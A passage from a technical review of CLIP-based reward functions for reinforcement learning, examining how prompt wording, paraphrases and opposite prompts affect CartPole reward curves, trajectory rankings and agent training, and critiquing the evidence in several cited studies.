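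An opposite prompt such as "fallen over, lying flat instead of upright" can run into the same difficulty. A person reads "instead of upright" as reinforcing the description of a fallen pole, but in an encoder that mostly adds up words, "upright" moves the embedding towards frames of an upright pole. If an experiment with this prompt found no reversal in the ranking, the encoder might be insensitive to the pole's angle, or the word "upright" might have spoiled the control. "A pole lying flat" would be a cleaner test.

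*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) tests encoders on images that each have two true captions in different words and a false one, which *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) describes as closer in wording to one of the true captions. All the models had difficulty, especially when the false caption swapped objects or attributes or replaced a relation. In Delisle and Perona's more recent runs, the smallest CLIP model scored 65.5% and the best encoder 75.8%, with chance at 50%.

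Putting "upright" at the end of the prompt might weaken its effect. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that CLIP gives more weight to the early words of a caption. But the evidence comes from captions of several sentences, so word position could have only a small effect in a seven-word prompt.

Retraining reduces the problem with negation. Alhamoud and colleagues generated tens of millions of captions with negations and fine-tuned CLIP on them, which raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions for one dataset from 39.2% to 54.4%. The same training with ordinary captions lowered accuracy to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negations. How much retraining can achieve is disputed. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that a single shared embedding space cannot meet all the geometric conditions needed to represent objects, attributes, spatial relations and negation. If that is right, more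 data can improve the trade-off between these abilities but cannot remove it.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

Paraphrasing a query changes its words but should not change how CLIP ranks images for it. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) shows that CLIP retrieved different images for "a newly married couple walking down a street" and "a recently wed couple strolling down a road". Across 4,155 pairs of queries and human-checked paraphrases, the average overlap between the two top-ten lists of images was 67%.

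They then retrained the text encoder and left the image encoder unchanged. A language model rewrote millions of web captions in plain language and then paraphrased them, and the training pulled the embeddings of matching versions together. The overlap rose to 72%, so CLIP became somewhat more consistent across paraphrases. Its accuracy on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' relation test, which checks whether a model can tell who is doing what to whom, rose only from 59.7% to 60.7%.

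*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) compared more kinds of rewording. The study used seven encoders to rank about a million video frames for each of 190 search queries and their variants. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results a great deal. Shuffling the words had a milder effect than cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords, and even adding a full stop at the end changed the ranking. An encoder that used a large language model for text was the most robust to paraphrases. These results suggest that, in a pole prompt, replacing "upright" with "vertical" is riskier than moving "upright" to another place in the sentence.

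Ranking a million frames is a hard test because many frames fit a query about equally well, so tiny changes in score can reorder the top of the list. CartPole is an easier test, since the reward only has to be higher for upright poles than for leaning or fallen ones.

Measurements bear out the warning from the bounds that text similarity is a poor guide to whether two prompts will act alike. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) used six prompts for people in a system that locates objects in images. "A person" and "a human" had a similarity of 0.94, yet the system's results differed on 17% of images, and across all pairs of prompts text similarity explained only 34% of the variation in disagreement. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) found similarities just as high between long captions of different images, such as two different sports cars. Put next to the figures for negation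 and for Garg and Shani's edits, these results show no threshold that separates paraphrases from changes of meaning:

| Pair of texts | Cosine similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "a person" and "a human" | 0.94 | Yes |
| Near-duplicate captions of different images | 0.93–0.97 | No |
| A concept with and without "not" | about 0.95 | No |
| A caption with one object's colour changed | 0.943 | No |
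| A caption with one spatial relation changed | 0.992 | No |

The encoders and caption lengths differ between rows, so small differences in similarity are not meaningful. But the highest similarity is between two captions that give conflicting locations for the same thing.

Training an encoder to detect changes in meaning can make it worse at handling paraphrases. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) raised this concern about models fine-tuned on subtly wrong captions, and Delisle and Perona's results include a clear case, CLoVe, which was trained this way. It scored highest on a benchmark where the model only has to reject a false caption (84.9%, against 78.6% for the comparable CLIP model), but lowest on SugarCrepe++, which adds a reworded true caption (56.1%, against CLIP's 65.5%).

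In *Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Paraphrasing and Negation*, Ngan, Townsend and colleagues (2025) tried to train for both paraphrases and negations at once. When they fine-tuned on SugarCrepe++ with only a penalty for placing negated captions near the originals, the share of paraphrases that retrieved the right image fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. Adding a term that pulls paraphrases together raised it to 53.1%, still below the 60.0% of the model trained with neither term. An encoder that has improved on opposite prompts therefore needs to be tested separately on paraphrases.

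None of these studies compared instructions with captions, so the difference between them is harder to judge. CLIP learned from text that accompanies pictures, which probably includes many phrases like "a pole standing upright on a cart" and few like "keep the pole upright". "Keep" describes something that happens over time, which a single frame cannot show, and the instruction leaves out the cart. Tran and Rossetto's results with shortened queries suggest that such omissions can change a ranking. But both prompts contain "pole" and "upright", the words that should matter most to an encoder that largely ignores grammar. The caption looks like the safer choice, but finding out whether an agent learns differently from it would require training runs that change only the template.

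## Reward curves for different CartPole prompts

Before training an agent, a researcher can check a prompt by placing the pole at a series of angles, rendering a frame at each, and plotting the CLIP reward against the angle. The curve shows whether the reward is highest when the pole is vertical and how steeply it falls on either side.

### The first curves

Rocamonde and colleagues plotted this curve only for the goal sentence "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", and it peaked when the pole was vertical. The curve therefore shows that CLIP can recognise an upright pole, but not how much the wording mattered. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trains agents on feedback from a vision-language model, reused the sentence for its CLIP comparison on CartPole because it had already worked. Since the prompt was chosen for its earlier success, its results don't indicate how an untried prompt would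 do.

Rocamonde and colleagues' curves for MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley to a flag, show how much the graphics affect the reward. They used the prompt "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and plotted the reward against the car's horizontal position. With the standard, very plain graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was badly shaped. When they added realistic textures and a correction described below, the curve had much the same shape as the hill, and agents learned the task. Without the textures, agents failed even though the researchers also gave them a bonus for reaching the goal.

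The same thing happened with the simulated humanoid. The kneeling prompt produced a 36% success rate with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera position was also improved. A reward curve therefore depends on both the prompt and the rendering, so the best prompt for one rendering may not be the best for another.

### Adding a second sentence

The correction is goal-baseline regularisation, which uses the neutral prompt, or baseline ("pole and cart" for CartPole), to try to remove the parts of a frame's embedding that have nothing to do with the task. The program embeds both sentences and scales the vectors to length 1, giving g for the goal and b for the baseline. The line through these two points represents what the goal sentence adds to the baseline, here roughly "vertically upright on top of". The program then finds the point on the line nearest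 to the frame's embedding s, which is the projection proj(s), and moves s a fraction α of the way towards it. The reward depends on how far the result is from g:

R(s) = 1 − ½‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine reward. At α = 1 only the frame's position along the line counts. For values in between, the formula simplifies, because the distance from s to the line is at right angles to the distance along it:

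R(s) = (1 − α)² R₀(s) + [1 − (1 − α)²] R₁(s)

R₀ is the cosine reward and R₁ is the full-strength reward. At α = 0.5, the cosine reward has a weight of only a quarter.

The wording of the baseline can matter as much as that of the goal, as an invented example shows. It has one goal prompt and two possible baselines, each with a text similarity of 0.9 to the goal:

| Quantity | Upright frame | Fallen frame |
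|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the goal prompt | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to the first baseline | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to the second baseline | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Full-strength reward with the first baseline | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Full-strength reward with the second baseline | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The second baseline favours the upright frame even more than the goal prompt does, so subtracting enough of its influence makes the fallen frame score higher. At α = 0.5 the upright frame still scores higher, at 0.810 to 0.803, and the ranking reverses only once α passes about 0.7. A moderate α thus gives some protection against a poorly chosen baseline. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1, though they did not test different baselines.

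On CartPole the correction made little difference, and the reward curve peaked at the vertical at every plotted α. This is weak evidence that the wording matters, because if CLIP gave upright frames a higher score under any sentence about poles, a strong correction should have removed much of the peak. On the humanoid, the correction brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models, but it did not fix the three poses that agents had failed to learn reliably, and large values of α made those worse.

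An earlier reward also used two descriptions. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, proposed ZeST, which compares changes instead of states. It measures how well the change from the first frame to the current one matches the change from a description of the start to a description of the goal. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which the second sentence names the inverse action, such as closing the microwave when the goal is to open it:

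R(sₜ) = (sₜ − s₀) · (g − b)

Here s₀ is the first frame and b is the inverse prompt. Multiplying out the formula shows that s₀ only adds a constant to every reward in the episode, so the formula ranks frames by g·s − b·s. Full-strength regularisation ranks them the same way as long as no frame lies beyond the goal on the line. The methods differ mainly in the prompt they subtract, which is the opposite of the goal for ZeST and neutral for regularisation.

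Swapping the two sentences in a ZeST reward flips its sign for every frame, so the ranking of frames always reverses under the opposite prompt, even if the difference between the sentences has nothing to do with the task. The reward therefore always passes an opposite-prompt test, and only a comparison with the ground truth can show whether it works.

Text goals did much worse than image goals when Cui and colleagues used ZeST to pick out frames of completed tasks from recordings of a simulated kitchen robot. When the goal was a sentence, 9.8% of the 25 highest-scoring frames were correct on average, compared with 11.4% for frames picked at random. The figure was 60.7% when the goal was photographs from the internet and 90.8% when it was images of the same kitchen. Adeniji and colleagues plotted ZeST and two video-based rewards over expert episodes of robot tasks and found all of them too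 noisy to train on directly. They used language rewards only to encourage exploration in an earlier training phase.

Designers of driving agents have also used contrasting sentences. *VLM-RL* (2024) pairs a desired description, such as "the road is clear with no car accidents", with an undesired one, such as "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, describe the resulting reward as a weighted difference between the frame's similarity to each description. CLIP often handles negations poorly, so the phrase "no car accidents" may raise the score of a frame that shows an accident. Tetteh and Fleming instead average over several desired and several undesired descriptions. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) studies a score of this kind with four positive and four negative captions. Rewording one of four captions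 moves their average a quarter as far as it moves that caption's own score, which should make the reward less sensitive to any single phrase.

*MARVL* has a newer variant that also projects the images. Its text direction runs from the baseline "robot arm" to a subtask such as "robot press button", and its image direction from a picture of the start to a picture of the subtask's goal. The method multiplies the part of each embedding perpendicular to its direction by 1 − α, then takes the cosine similarity of the results. During successful runs, the raw CLIP reward fluctuated and often fell as the robot approached the goal, while the projected reward rose steadily. Agents trained without the projection eventually succeeded, but needed more training.

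The improvement comes with less reliance on language. At α = 1, a frame's projected embedding can only move along the line between the two pictures' embeddings, so the pictures determine which visual changes count as progress. The sentences affect only whether, and how steeply, the reward rises along that line. A CartPole version would need a picture of a balanced pole, and we would learn less about the prompt from its curve than from Rocamonde and colleagues' curve.

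### Comparing goal prompts

In a 2025 Stanford course project, three students made the missing comparison by plotting the CLIP reward against the pole's angle for several goal prompts, from "vertical pole" to "a wooden pole standing perfectly vertical on a cart". The curves differed in shape, and "vertical pole" had the clearest peak at the vertical. This is direct evidence that the wording of the prompt can change a CartPole reward by more than a constant.

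The prompts were not exact paraphrases, though. The longer one adds a material, a cart and the word "perfectly", and "wooden" could raise the score of any frame with wood-like colours, whatever the pole's angle. The result fits Delisle and Perona's finding that encoders distinguish poses less well with long captions, but this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of the added details. It would also have been useful to test an opposite prompt such as "fallen pole", because if its reward had also peaked at the vertical, the adjective would have had little to do with the peak.

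The students also tried several baselines and values of α. Higher values of α sharpened the peak but made the curve less stable, so the students settled on 0.25 to 0.5. The cosine reward still has a weight of 56% at α = 0.25 and 25% at α = 0.5, so the baseline only partly determines the reward.

They then trained agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method. Agents trained with the CLIP reward solved CartPole but needed about three times as many training steps as those trained with a reward from Qwen-VL, a model that takes a frame as input and generates a number as text. Agents learned faster with Qwen-VL than with CartPole's own reward of 1 per step, and giving the model example frames with hand-chosen scores helped further.

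We can learn little about phrasing from this comparison, because Qwen-VL received far more information than CLIP, which was given a short description. Qwen-VL's prompt specified a centred cart as well as an upright pole, gave the angle at which the agent fails and included an instruction to interpolate between the best and worst cases. The students also selected the CLIP prompt from its reward curve before training, so their results don't show whether agents would have failed with the prompts they rejected. And if they kept CartPole's early termination, the agent would have learned to balance the pole from almost any positive reward.

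### Measuring the quality of a curve

To choose between prompts, the students used a peak ratio, the reward at the target state divided by the average reward over all states. This is a sensible way to check that the reward stands out at the goal, but the ratio changes if a constant is added to every reward. If the reward is 0.30 at the target and 0.28 on average, the ratio is 1.07. Subtracting 0.25 from every reward raises it to 0.05/0.03 = 1.67, although the best policy in episodes of fixed length stays the same.

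The ratio is also not a fair way to compare different values of α. In the example with two baselines, the first baseline at full strength moves both rewards close to 1. The ratio, averaged over the two frames, drops from 1.07 to 1.004, although the upright frame still gets the higher reward.

EPIC distance avoids this flaw, because for rewards that depend only on the current frame it is determined by their correlation ρ. Rocamonde and colleagues show that when the ground-truth reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is

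ρ = (σ_R / σ_CLIP) × (average CLIP reward in goal states − average in other states)

where σ_R and σ_CLIP are the standard deviations of the true reward and the CLIP reward. A constant added to every CLIP reward cancels in the subtraction, and a positive factor cancels in the division.

The following invented curves show how the two measures can disagree. The ground-truth reward is 1 when the pole is vertical and 0 at the other four angles.

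| Curve | −40° | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° | Peak ratio | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| First prompt, minus 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.67 | 0.21 |
| Second prompt | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.56 |

Without the subtraction, the second prompt has a better peak ratio than the first but a worse EPIC distance. Its reward is highest when the pole leans 20 degrees to one side, so an agent could get more reward by holding the pole at a lean than by keeping it upright. Its ρ is still 0.38, because the vertical scores above the average of the other angles. A positive correlation therefore doesn't show that the reward peaks at the vertical.

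Gleave and colleagues also prove that EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two paraphrases that are each 0.1 from the ground truth are at most 0.2 apart.

The distance depends on which states are used to calculate it. If we drop the two outermost angles, the first prompt's distance falls from 0.21 to 0. Distances are therefore comparable only when they are calculated from the same frames. Rocamonde and colleagues weighted all states equally for CartPole, but for the humanoid they used states that a trained agent visited. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a related objection, that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on inputs outside their training distribution, where the rewards can be inaccurate.

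A distance of zero from a yes-or-no ground truth isn't always the best target, either. The first prompt's distance of 0.21 comes entirely from scoring a 40-degree lean below a 20-degree one. That difference is useful to an agent that hasn't yet learned to balance, because it shows which falls were closer to success.

We also can't tell from the distance when an agent will start to succeed. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on the kneeling task. The distance to human labels shrank steadily as the models grew, but agents trained with the three smaller models never learned to kneel, while agents trained with the largest always did. A small difference in distance between two CartPole prompts might likewise have no effect on the agent, or it might determine whether the agent succeeds.

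### What the pole's angle leaves out

Most of these curves vary only the pole's angle, one of the four numbers that describe CartPole's state. The two velocities can't affect a CLIP reward directly because a single frame doesn't show them, so a pole swinging through the vertical gets the same reward as one at rest there. The cart's position is visible, so it can also change the reward.

This matters because prompts may differ in what they specify about the cart. The students give the example prompt "a cart in the middle of the screen with an upright pole on top". With the cart fixed at the centre, this prompt's reward curve over the pole angle could look like the curve for "vertical pole". But an agent trained on the students' prompt might keep the cart centred, while one trained on "vertical pole" might drift to wherever CLIP gives a slightly higher score.

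In *Subgoals as Compass*, Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) partly account for cart position by plotting the average CartPole reward at each pole angle from 0 to 90 degrees, with a band for the variation across positions. The average rises steadily as the pole approaches the vertical. But their reward used five phrases, from "lying flat" to "straight upward", together with ten labelled example images for each, so the smooth curve can't be attributed to the phrases alone. They write that such rewards are "often highly sensitive to prompt design", but the CartPole curve covers only one set of phrases.

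A complete map is possible when there are few states, as the students showed with Minigrid, where an agent moves around a small grid to reach a green square. They computed the CLIP reward for every square and every direction the agent could face, with the goal prompt "grid with red triangle on top of green square". The goal square scored highest, as it should, but all the rewards lay between about 0.53 and 0.58, with little variation among the other squares. Agents trained on this reward moved about at random and never learned the task. (Storing the map in a table did cut the training time from over ten hours to minutes.)

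The students blame CLIP's inability to tell similar states apart. This is probably part of the explanation, because a nearly flat reward gives the agent no signal that it is getting closer. But it can't be the whole explanation, since agents easily learned the task from Minigrid's own reward, which is also flat, at zero, until they reach the goal. Another possible cause is that standard Minigrid episodes end at the goal. If the students kept that rule, an agent that finished would collect about 0.58 once, while one that wandered for ten more steps would collect more than 5. Rewording the prompt wouldn't fix that as long as every step earned a positive reward of similar size. Choi and colleagues found that Rocamonde and colleagues' method also failed on a harder Minigrid task with a key and a door, even with a separate prompt for each stage.

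A CartPole frame shows only the cart's position and the pole's angle, so a map of its CLIP reward would need only two dimensions. A grid of 100 positions by 100 angles has 10,000 frames. At the 5 milliseconds per frame that *Reward-Zero* measured for CLIP, scoring them would take under a minute. Each further prompt would then need only one text embedding and 10,000 dot products, so a researcher could compare hundreds of paraphrases and opposite prompts on the same frames before training any agents.

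## CartPole agents and trajectory rankings under reworded goals

Only a training run can show what an agent learns from a prompt, because a reward curve just shows how single frames score under it. Rahman and Wachs trained CartPole agents under three wordings of the goal. In their framework, InfeRL, the reward at each step is a CLIP-style cosine similarity for the latest frame or short clip. The agent's network also receives the prompt's embedding, which stays constant during a run. This input therefore carries no information about the pole, though it could slightly affect how fast the network learns.

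Rahman and Wachs write that they test robustness "by rephrasing instructions or altering emphasis". They report only training times for three CartPole prompts and rankings of recorded episodes under three prompts in each of four environments, and no experiment changes only the emphasis of a sentence. They had presented an earlier version of the paper, *Intent-Based Reward Inference for Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, which Rahman lists as the one on aligning reinforcement learning experimentalists and theorists. The abstract of that version describes agents that learn from language goals but doesn't mention comparing wordings.

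### Training under three prompts

The training runs used PPO, and all three prompts describe an upright pole:

| Goal prompt | Kendall's τ | Steps to solve | Episodes to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep the pole upright" | 0.980 | 29,000 | 317 |
| "The pole is nearly vertical (upright), and the cart is near the center" | 0.981 | 27,000 | 298 |
| The second prompt with "of the track" added | 0.983 | 27,000 | 294 |

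Here τ measures how closely the ranking of a set of recorded episodes by inferred return matches their ranking by true return. With the slowest prompt, the agent needed only 7% more steps than with the other two. Rahman and Wachs conclude that in simple environments the inferred rewards are robust to small changes in language.

Only the last two prompts are close paraphrases of each other. The first is an instruction instead of a description, leaves out "nearly vertical", and does not mention the cart. An agent could satisfy it anywhere on the track, so the obvious thing to compare is where the carts ended up, which time to solve doesn't measure.

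It is also hard to tell how much of the 2,000-step gap is chance. Rahman and Wachs ran each experiment with five random seeds but report only one figure per prompt, with no spread. Their comparison of algorithms gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. In it, PPO solved the same CartPole task in 12,000 steps, apparently with the longest of the three prompts, which is the goal they list for that task. In the prompt comparison, PPO took 27,000 steps with that prompt. The 15,000-step difference is more than seven times the largest gap between prompts.

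The paper doesn't define "solved", and its two experiments may have used different definitions. The numbers of episodes are close, 280 and 294, but the episodes averaged 43 steps in one experiment and 92 in the other. OpenAI's original criterion for the 200-step version of CartPole required an average of at least 195 steps over 100 consecutive episodes. That takes at least 19,500 steps, so the agents in the prompt experiment could have met it but the 12,000-step agent could not.

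Rahman and Wachs also write that a prompt's τ "strongly predicts PPO performance". In their three results, a higher τ does go with fewer episodes, but that order would occur by chance one time in six. The τ values span only 0.003, and the second prompt's τ differed by 0.002 between this test (0.981) and the separate ranking test (0.983). The claim is also hard to reconcile with the finding of robustness, because if wording hardly affects training time, there is very little variation for τ to predict.

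A proper test would need prompts with very different values of τ, or at least a prompt that ought to fail. The ranking test included one such failure prompt, "The pole has fallen over, lying flat instead of upright", which scored 0.979. A straight line fitted to the three training results predicts that an agent rewarded for matching this sentence would learn to balance the pole in about 319 episodes, almost the same as with "keep the pole upright". Rahman and Wachs don't report training an agent on this prompt. The prediction looks absurd, but it may well be correct because of how their episodes end.

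### Did the episodes end early?

Rahman and Wachs do not say outright whether they kept CartPole's early termination, but dividing their step counts by their episode counts gives the answer:

| Training run on basic CartPole | Steps | Episodes | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 45,000 | 254 | 177 |
| PPO, algorithm comparison | 12,000 | 280 | 43 |
| DQN | 58,000 | 2,024 | 29 |
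| PPO, "keep the pole upright" | 29,000 | 317 | 91 |
| PPO, "near the center" | 27,000 | 298 | 91 |
| PPO, "near the center of the track" | 27,000 | 294 | 92 |

The averages in the last column range from 29 to 177, so episodes ended when the agent failed. If episodes had a fixed length, every row would have the same value. The paper's plot of PPO training fits this, since it measures performance by how long the agent balances the pole "before termination".

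In another of their results, PPO learned CartPole almost equally well from the inferred reward and from the environment's own. They take this as confirmation that the model's semantic judgement can stand in for the standard reward, but early termination weakens that conclusion. The standard reward is 1 per step, and a CLIP reward that always stays near 0.27 is almost the same reward multiplied by 0.27. Because episodes end when the pole falls, an agent should learn about equally well from either, whatever the sentence. A control run with an irrelevant prompt, such as "a bowl of fruit", would show how much the sentence contributed. The same objection applies to their matching result on the inverted pendulum, a similar balancing task in the MuJoCo simulator.

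On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the inferred reward even appeared to work better than the environment's standard reward. Within 500,000 steps, agents trained on the inferred reward reached an average episode length of 715 steps, against 476 for agents trained on the standard one. Rahman and Wachs suggest that CLIP's prior knowledge may speed up early learning. Another possible explanation is that a nearly constant positive reward encourages only staying upright, which is what episode length measures, while the standard reward also encourages moving forward. The agent trained on the inferred reward learned to walk backwards. Training another agent on a constant reward would distinguish the two explanations.

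The prompt comparison used only PPO, which may also be a poor choice of algorithm for detecting effects of wording. When Rahman and Wachs increased the number of frames used to compute each reward from one to two and then four, PPO and REINFORCE needed about as many steps as before, while DQN learned faster. If DQN is more sensitive to step-by-step irregularities in the reward, it might also be more sensitive to a paraphrase that alters them.

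### Rankings under opposite prompts

For the ranking test, Rahman and Wachs recorded episodes, added up the inferred rewards in each one, and compared the resulting order with the order of the true returns. An agent acting at random produced the episodes for CartPole and the inverted pendulum. For Walker2D and Ant, a four-legged robot, they also used agents trained for 500,000 steps, a quarter of the usual training, because random actions rarely produce walking. Each environment had two intended prompts and one opposite prompt. These are the values of τ:

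| Environment and source of episodes | Intended prompts | Opposite prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, random agent | 0.981, 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Inverted pendulum, random agent | 0.939, 0.930 | 0.925 |
| Walker2D, random agent | 0.337, 0.339 | 0.351 |
| Walker2D, partly trained agent | 0.859, 0.886 | 0.876 |
| Ant, random agent | −0.388, −0.328 | −0.459 |
| Ant, partly trained agent | 0.587, 0.538 | 0.595 |

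The opposite prompts should reverse the rankings, so their τ should have the opposite sign to that of the intended prompts. This doesn't happen in any row. The opposite prompt scores higher than both intended prompts in two rows, between them in one, and lower than both in three.

Rahman and Wachs read the table more favourably, taking the high CartPole scores, including the one for the fallen pole, as showing that order preservation is easy to satisfy in a well-structured environment. The measure is easy to satisfy there, but the fallen-pole score indicates a problem with the reward, because a description of a fallen pole should not rank the episodes with the longest balancing first. For Ant, they write that collapsed behaviours consistently rank below walking. The table can't show this because it has one score per prompt and none per behaviour.

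They also conclude that τ can guide the choice of prompt, because how well the rewards agree with the true returns depends on how well the prompt is designed. But on the episodes from the partly trained Ant, the prompt with the highest τ was "A four-legged robot collapsed on the ground, lying flat and not walking".

Episode length explains most of the pattern. On CartPole, the inferred and true returns ranked 100.0% of pairs in the same order under all three prompts, which after rounding means that fewer than one pair in 2,000 was in the wrong order. Adding up positive rewards favours longer episodes automatically, whereas CLIP probably could not tell a 20-step episode from a 21-step one by the look of the frames. If every reward lies between 0.27 and 0.28, one extra step guarantees a higher total for any episode shorter than 27 steps, and random CartPole episodes typically last about 20.

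Ties between episodes explain why τ is 0.98 instead of 1. Two episodes of the same length have the same true return, but their inferred returns usually differ slightly. Rahman and Wachs cite the SciPy library for their statistics, and its default version of Kendall's τ penalises such ties. If every other pair is in the right order, the result is

τ = √(1 − t)

where t is the share of pairs with equal true returns. A τ of 0.981 corresponds to t = 3.8%, which is plausible when most random episodes last between 10 and 40 steps. The inverted pendulum's scores correspond to 12–14%, which would make sense if its random episodes are shorter and so tie more often.

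The share of ties depends on the recorded episodes, not on the prompt. If all three CartPole prompts had been tested on the same episodes, the few misordered pairs could have changed τ by only about 0.001. The τ values differ by up to 0.004, so Rahman and Wachs probably used new random episodes for each prompt. This would also explain why the same sentence has a τ of 0.983 in one table and 0.981 in another. The difference in τ between "keep the pole upright" and its opposite is no larger than the difference between those two values. If so, the τ values that supposedly predict training time would mostly reflect how many random episodes happened to last equally long.

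Episode length can even explain the negative scores on Ant. The standard Ant reward is 1 per step for staying in a healthy position, plus the forward speed, minus half the sum of the squared actions at eight joints. For random actions between −1 and 1, the action penalty averages 0.5 × 8 × ⅓ ≈ 1.33, so a random step that makes no progress has a reward of about −0.33. Longer random episodes therefore have lower true returns but higher inferred ones, which makes τ negative under every prompt. A partly trained agent that moves forward usually gets a positive reward per step, so τ becomes positive under every prompt. If Rahman and Wachs used this standard reward, episode length is enough to explain the change of sign.

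Switching from random to partly trained agents changed Ant's τ by 0.87 to 1.05, while changing the prompt shifted it by at most 0.13. The wording may account for some of that 0.13, but we can't distinguish its effect from chance without the number of episodes or a margin of error.

The encoder may also have failed to separate the prompts, since the opposite prompt for CartPole contains "upright" and those for the robots contain "not walking". Both explanations could be true, but the rankings give little evidence for or against this one, because the totals would follow episode length even with a good encoder. On CartPole, if episodes ended at the standard 12-degree limit, the recordings also never show a pole "lying flat", the state the opposite prompt should reward.

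Ranking episodes by average reward per step instead of total reward would separate the two explanations better. For example, a 12-step and a 30-step episode might average 0.272 and 0.274 per step under an upright prompt, and 0.278 and 0.276 under an opposite one. The longer episode would have a much higher total under both prompts, at over 8 against about 3.3, but a higher average only under the upright prompt. The averages would still cover only small leans, but they would show whether the prompt affects the ranking at all.

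### One prompt in episodes of fixed length

Rocamonde and colleagues trained CartPole agents without the help of early termination, and the agents still reached a 100% success rate at most strengths of goal-baseline regularisation. If the training reward included the penalty for dropping the pole, the agents could have learned to balance without CLIP, and their success would be weaker evidence that the goal sentence taught them to do it.

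Rocamonde and colleagues do not say clearly whether the penalty was part of the training reward, but it seems more likely that they used it only for evaluation. They write that their code computes rewards from CLIP instead of from the environment, and their pseudocode, written for the algorithm that trained the humanoid, stores only the CLIP reward with each step. Once every episode lasts 200 steps, CartPole's original reward gives every policy a return of 200, so they needed a different ground-truth reward to evaluate the trained agents. They also removed termination because it leaks information about whether the agent is succeeding, and a penalty during training would have leaked the same information. However, the appendix calls the penalty a negative reward that "the agent receives", which suggests that it was part of training.

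On that reading, this is much better evidence about language than anything in InfeRL's CartPole results. The agent got no extra reward for surviving, so it had to learn from the differences between the scores of upright, leaning and fallen poles. The success rate shows that, with this sentence, rendering and CLIP model, those differences were in the right direction and large enough to learn from.

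The runs at different regularisation strengths also provide some indirect evidence about rewording. Like a paraphrase, a change in strength alters the reward for each frame but not the task. The agents learned the task at most strengths, so the reward in CartPole can change a fair amount without preventing learning, presumably as long as upright frames still score highest. However, every run used the same two sentences, and a paraphrase could change the reward in a way that no regularisation strength does, for instance by giving a leaning pole the highest score. The experiment also had no opposite prompt as a control.

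### How good a test is CartPole?

Researchers in this literature mainly use CartPole to check that a training set-up works. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the reward comes from a vision-language model's preferences about the agent's behaviour. Before moving to robot tasks, the researchers ran two versions of the method on CartPole with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. Each run had 7,500 warm-up steps and 42,500 steps of training with the model's preferences, and both ended with a 100% success rate. They fairly describe this as a sanity test, since a task on which both versions score 100% can't show which is better. Two adequate prompts may be just as hard to tell apart by their final success rates.

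InfeRL supports only fairly modest conclusions about wording. PPO learned to balance the pole under all three prompts, and adding "of the track" made no visible difference to the training time. This is useful for training an agent in the same set-up, but it does not establish paraphrase invariance, because early termination can hide large differences between the rewards. The rankings also don't establish that the rewards respond to meaning. The result from Rocamonde and colleagues shows only that one sentence can work without early termination.

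A few changes would make the CartPole experiment more informative. Episodes would have a fixed length, and the training reward would come only from the vision-language model. The prompts would include several close paraphrases and a clear opposite, such as "a pole lying flat", and each prompt would need enough random seeds to show how much the results vary between runs. The researcher would record the pole's average angle and the cart's average position as well as the success rate.

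Repeating the same runs with early termination would test the explanation given here for InfeRL's results. If that explanation is right, agents would learn to balance under every prompt, including the opposite one, when a fall ends the episode.

All of this would take little compute. At 5 milliseconds per frame, CLIP scoring would take two and a half minutes for a run of 30,000 steps and about four hours for a run of 3 million, even without a precomputed map of the rewards.

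Even so, CartPole can test only a small part of language. A frame shows the pole's angle and the cart's position, so the prompts can vary little beyond words for "upright" and "centre". The task has no second object to confuse with the first and no order of steps to get wrong. If paraphrases turned out to be interchangeable on CartPole, that would be weak evidence about an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", where the reward has to depend on the word "middle".

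## Training runs where only the instruction was changed

Robot and phone tasks involve much more to describe than the cart-and-pole task does. Several groups have trained agents on these tasks with the same reward model but different instructions, then measured what the agents learned.

### Opening apps on Android

Tests of encoders leave open whether a goal works better as an instruction or as a caption. Baumli and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried both in 2023. Their agents operated a simulated Android phone by touching and swiping, and each task was to open a named app, such as Gmail or Calculator. They trained agents on a CLIP reward with four templates:

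- "Open [app]"
- "Open the [app] app"
- "Screenshot of [app]"
- "Screenshot of [app] on Android"

They report that the template can significantly affect the true return, and that more descriptive and specific templates did better. They hypothesize that describing the finished state works better than using an action verb such as "open", because CLIP learned from captions.

The comparison fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it in isolation, because replacing "Open" with "Screenshot of" both removes the verb and adds the word "screenshot", which probably accompanied many pictures of app screens in CLIP's training data. "A picture of [app]" would have removed the verb without adding that word. The two instructions closest to being paraphrases are "Open Gmail" and "Open the Gmail app", but the longer one also specifies that Gmail is an app.

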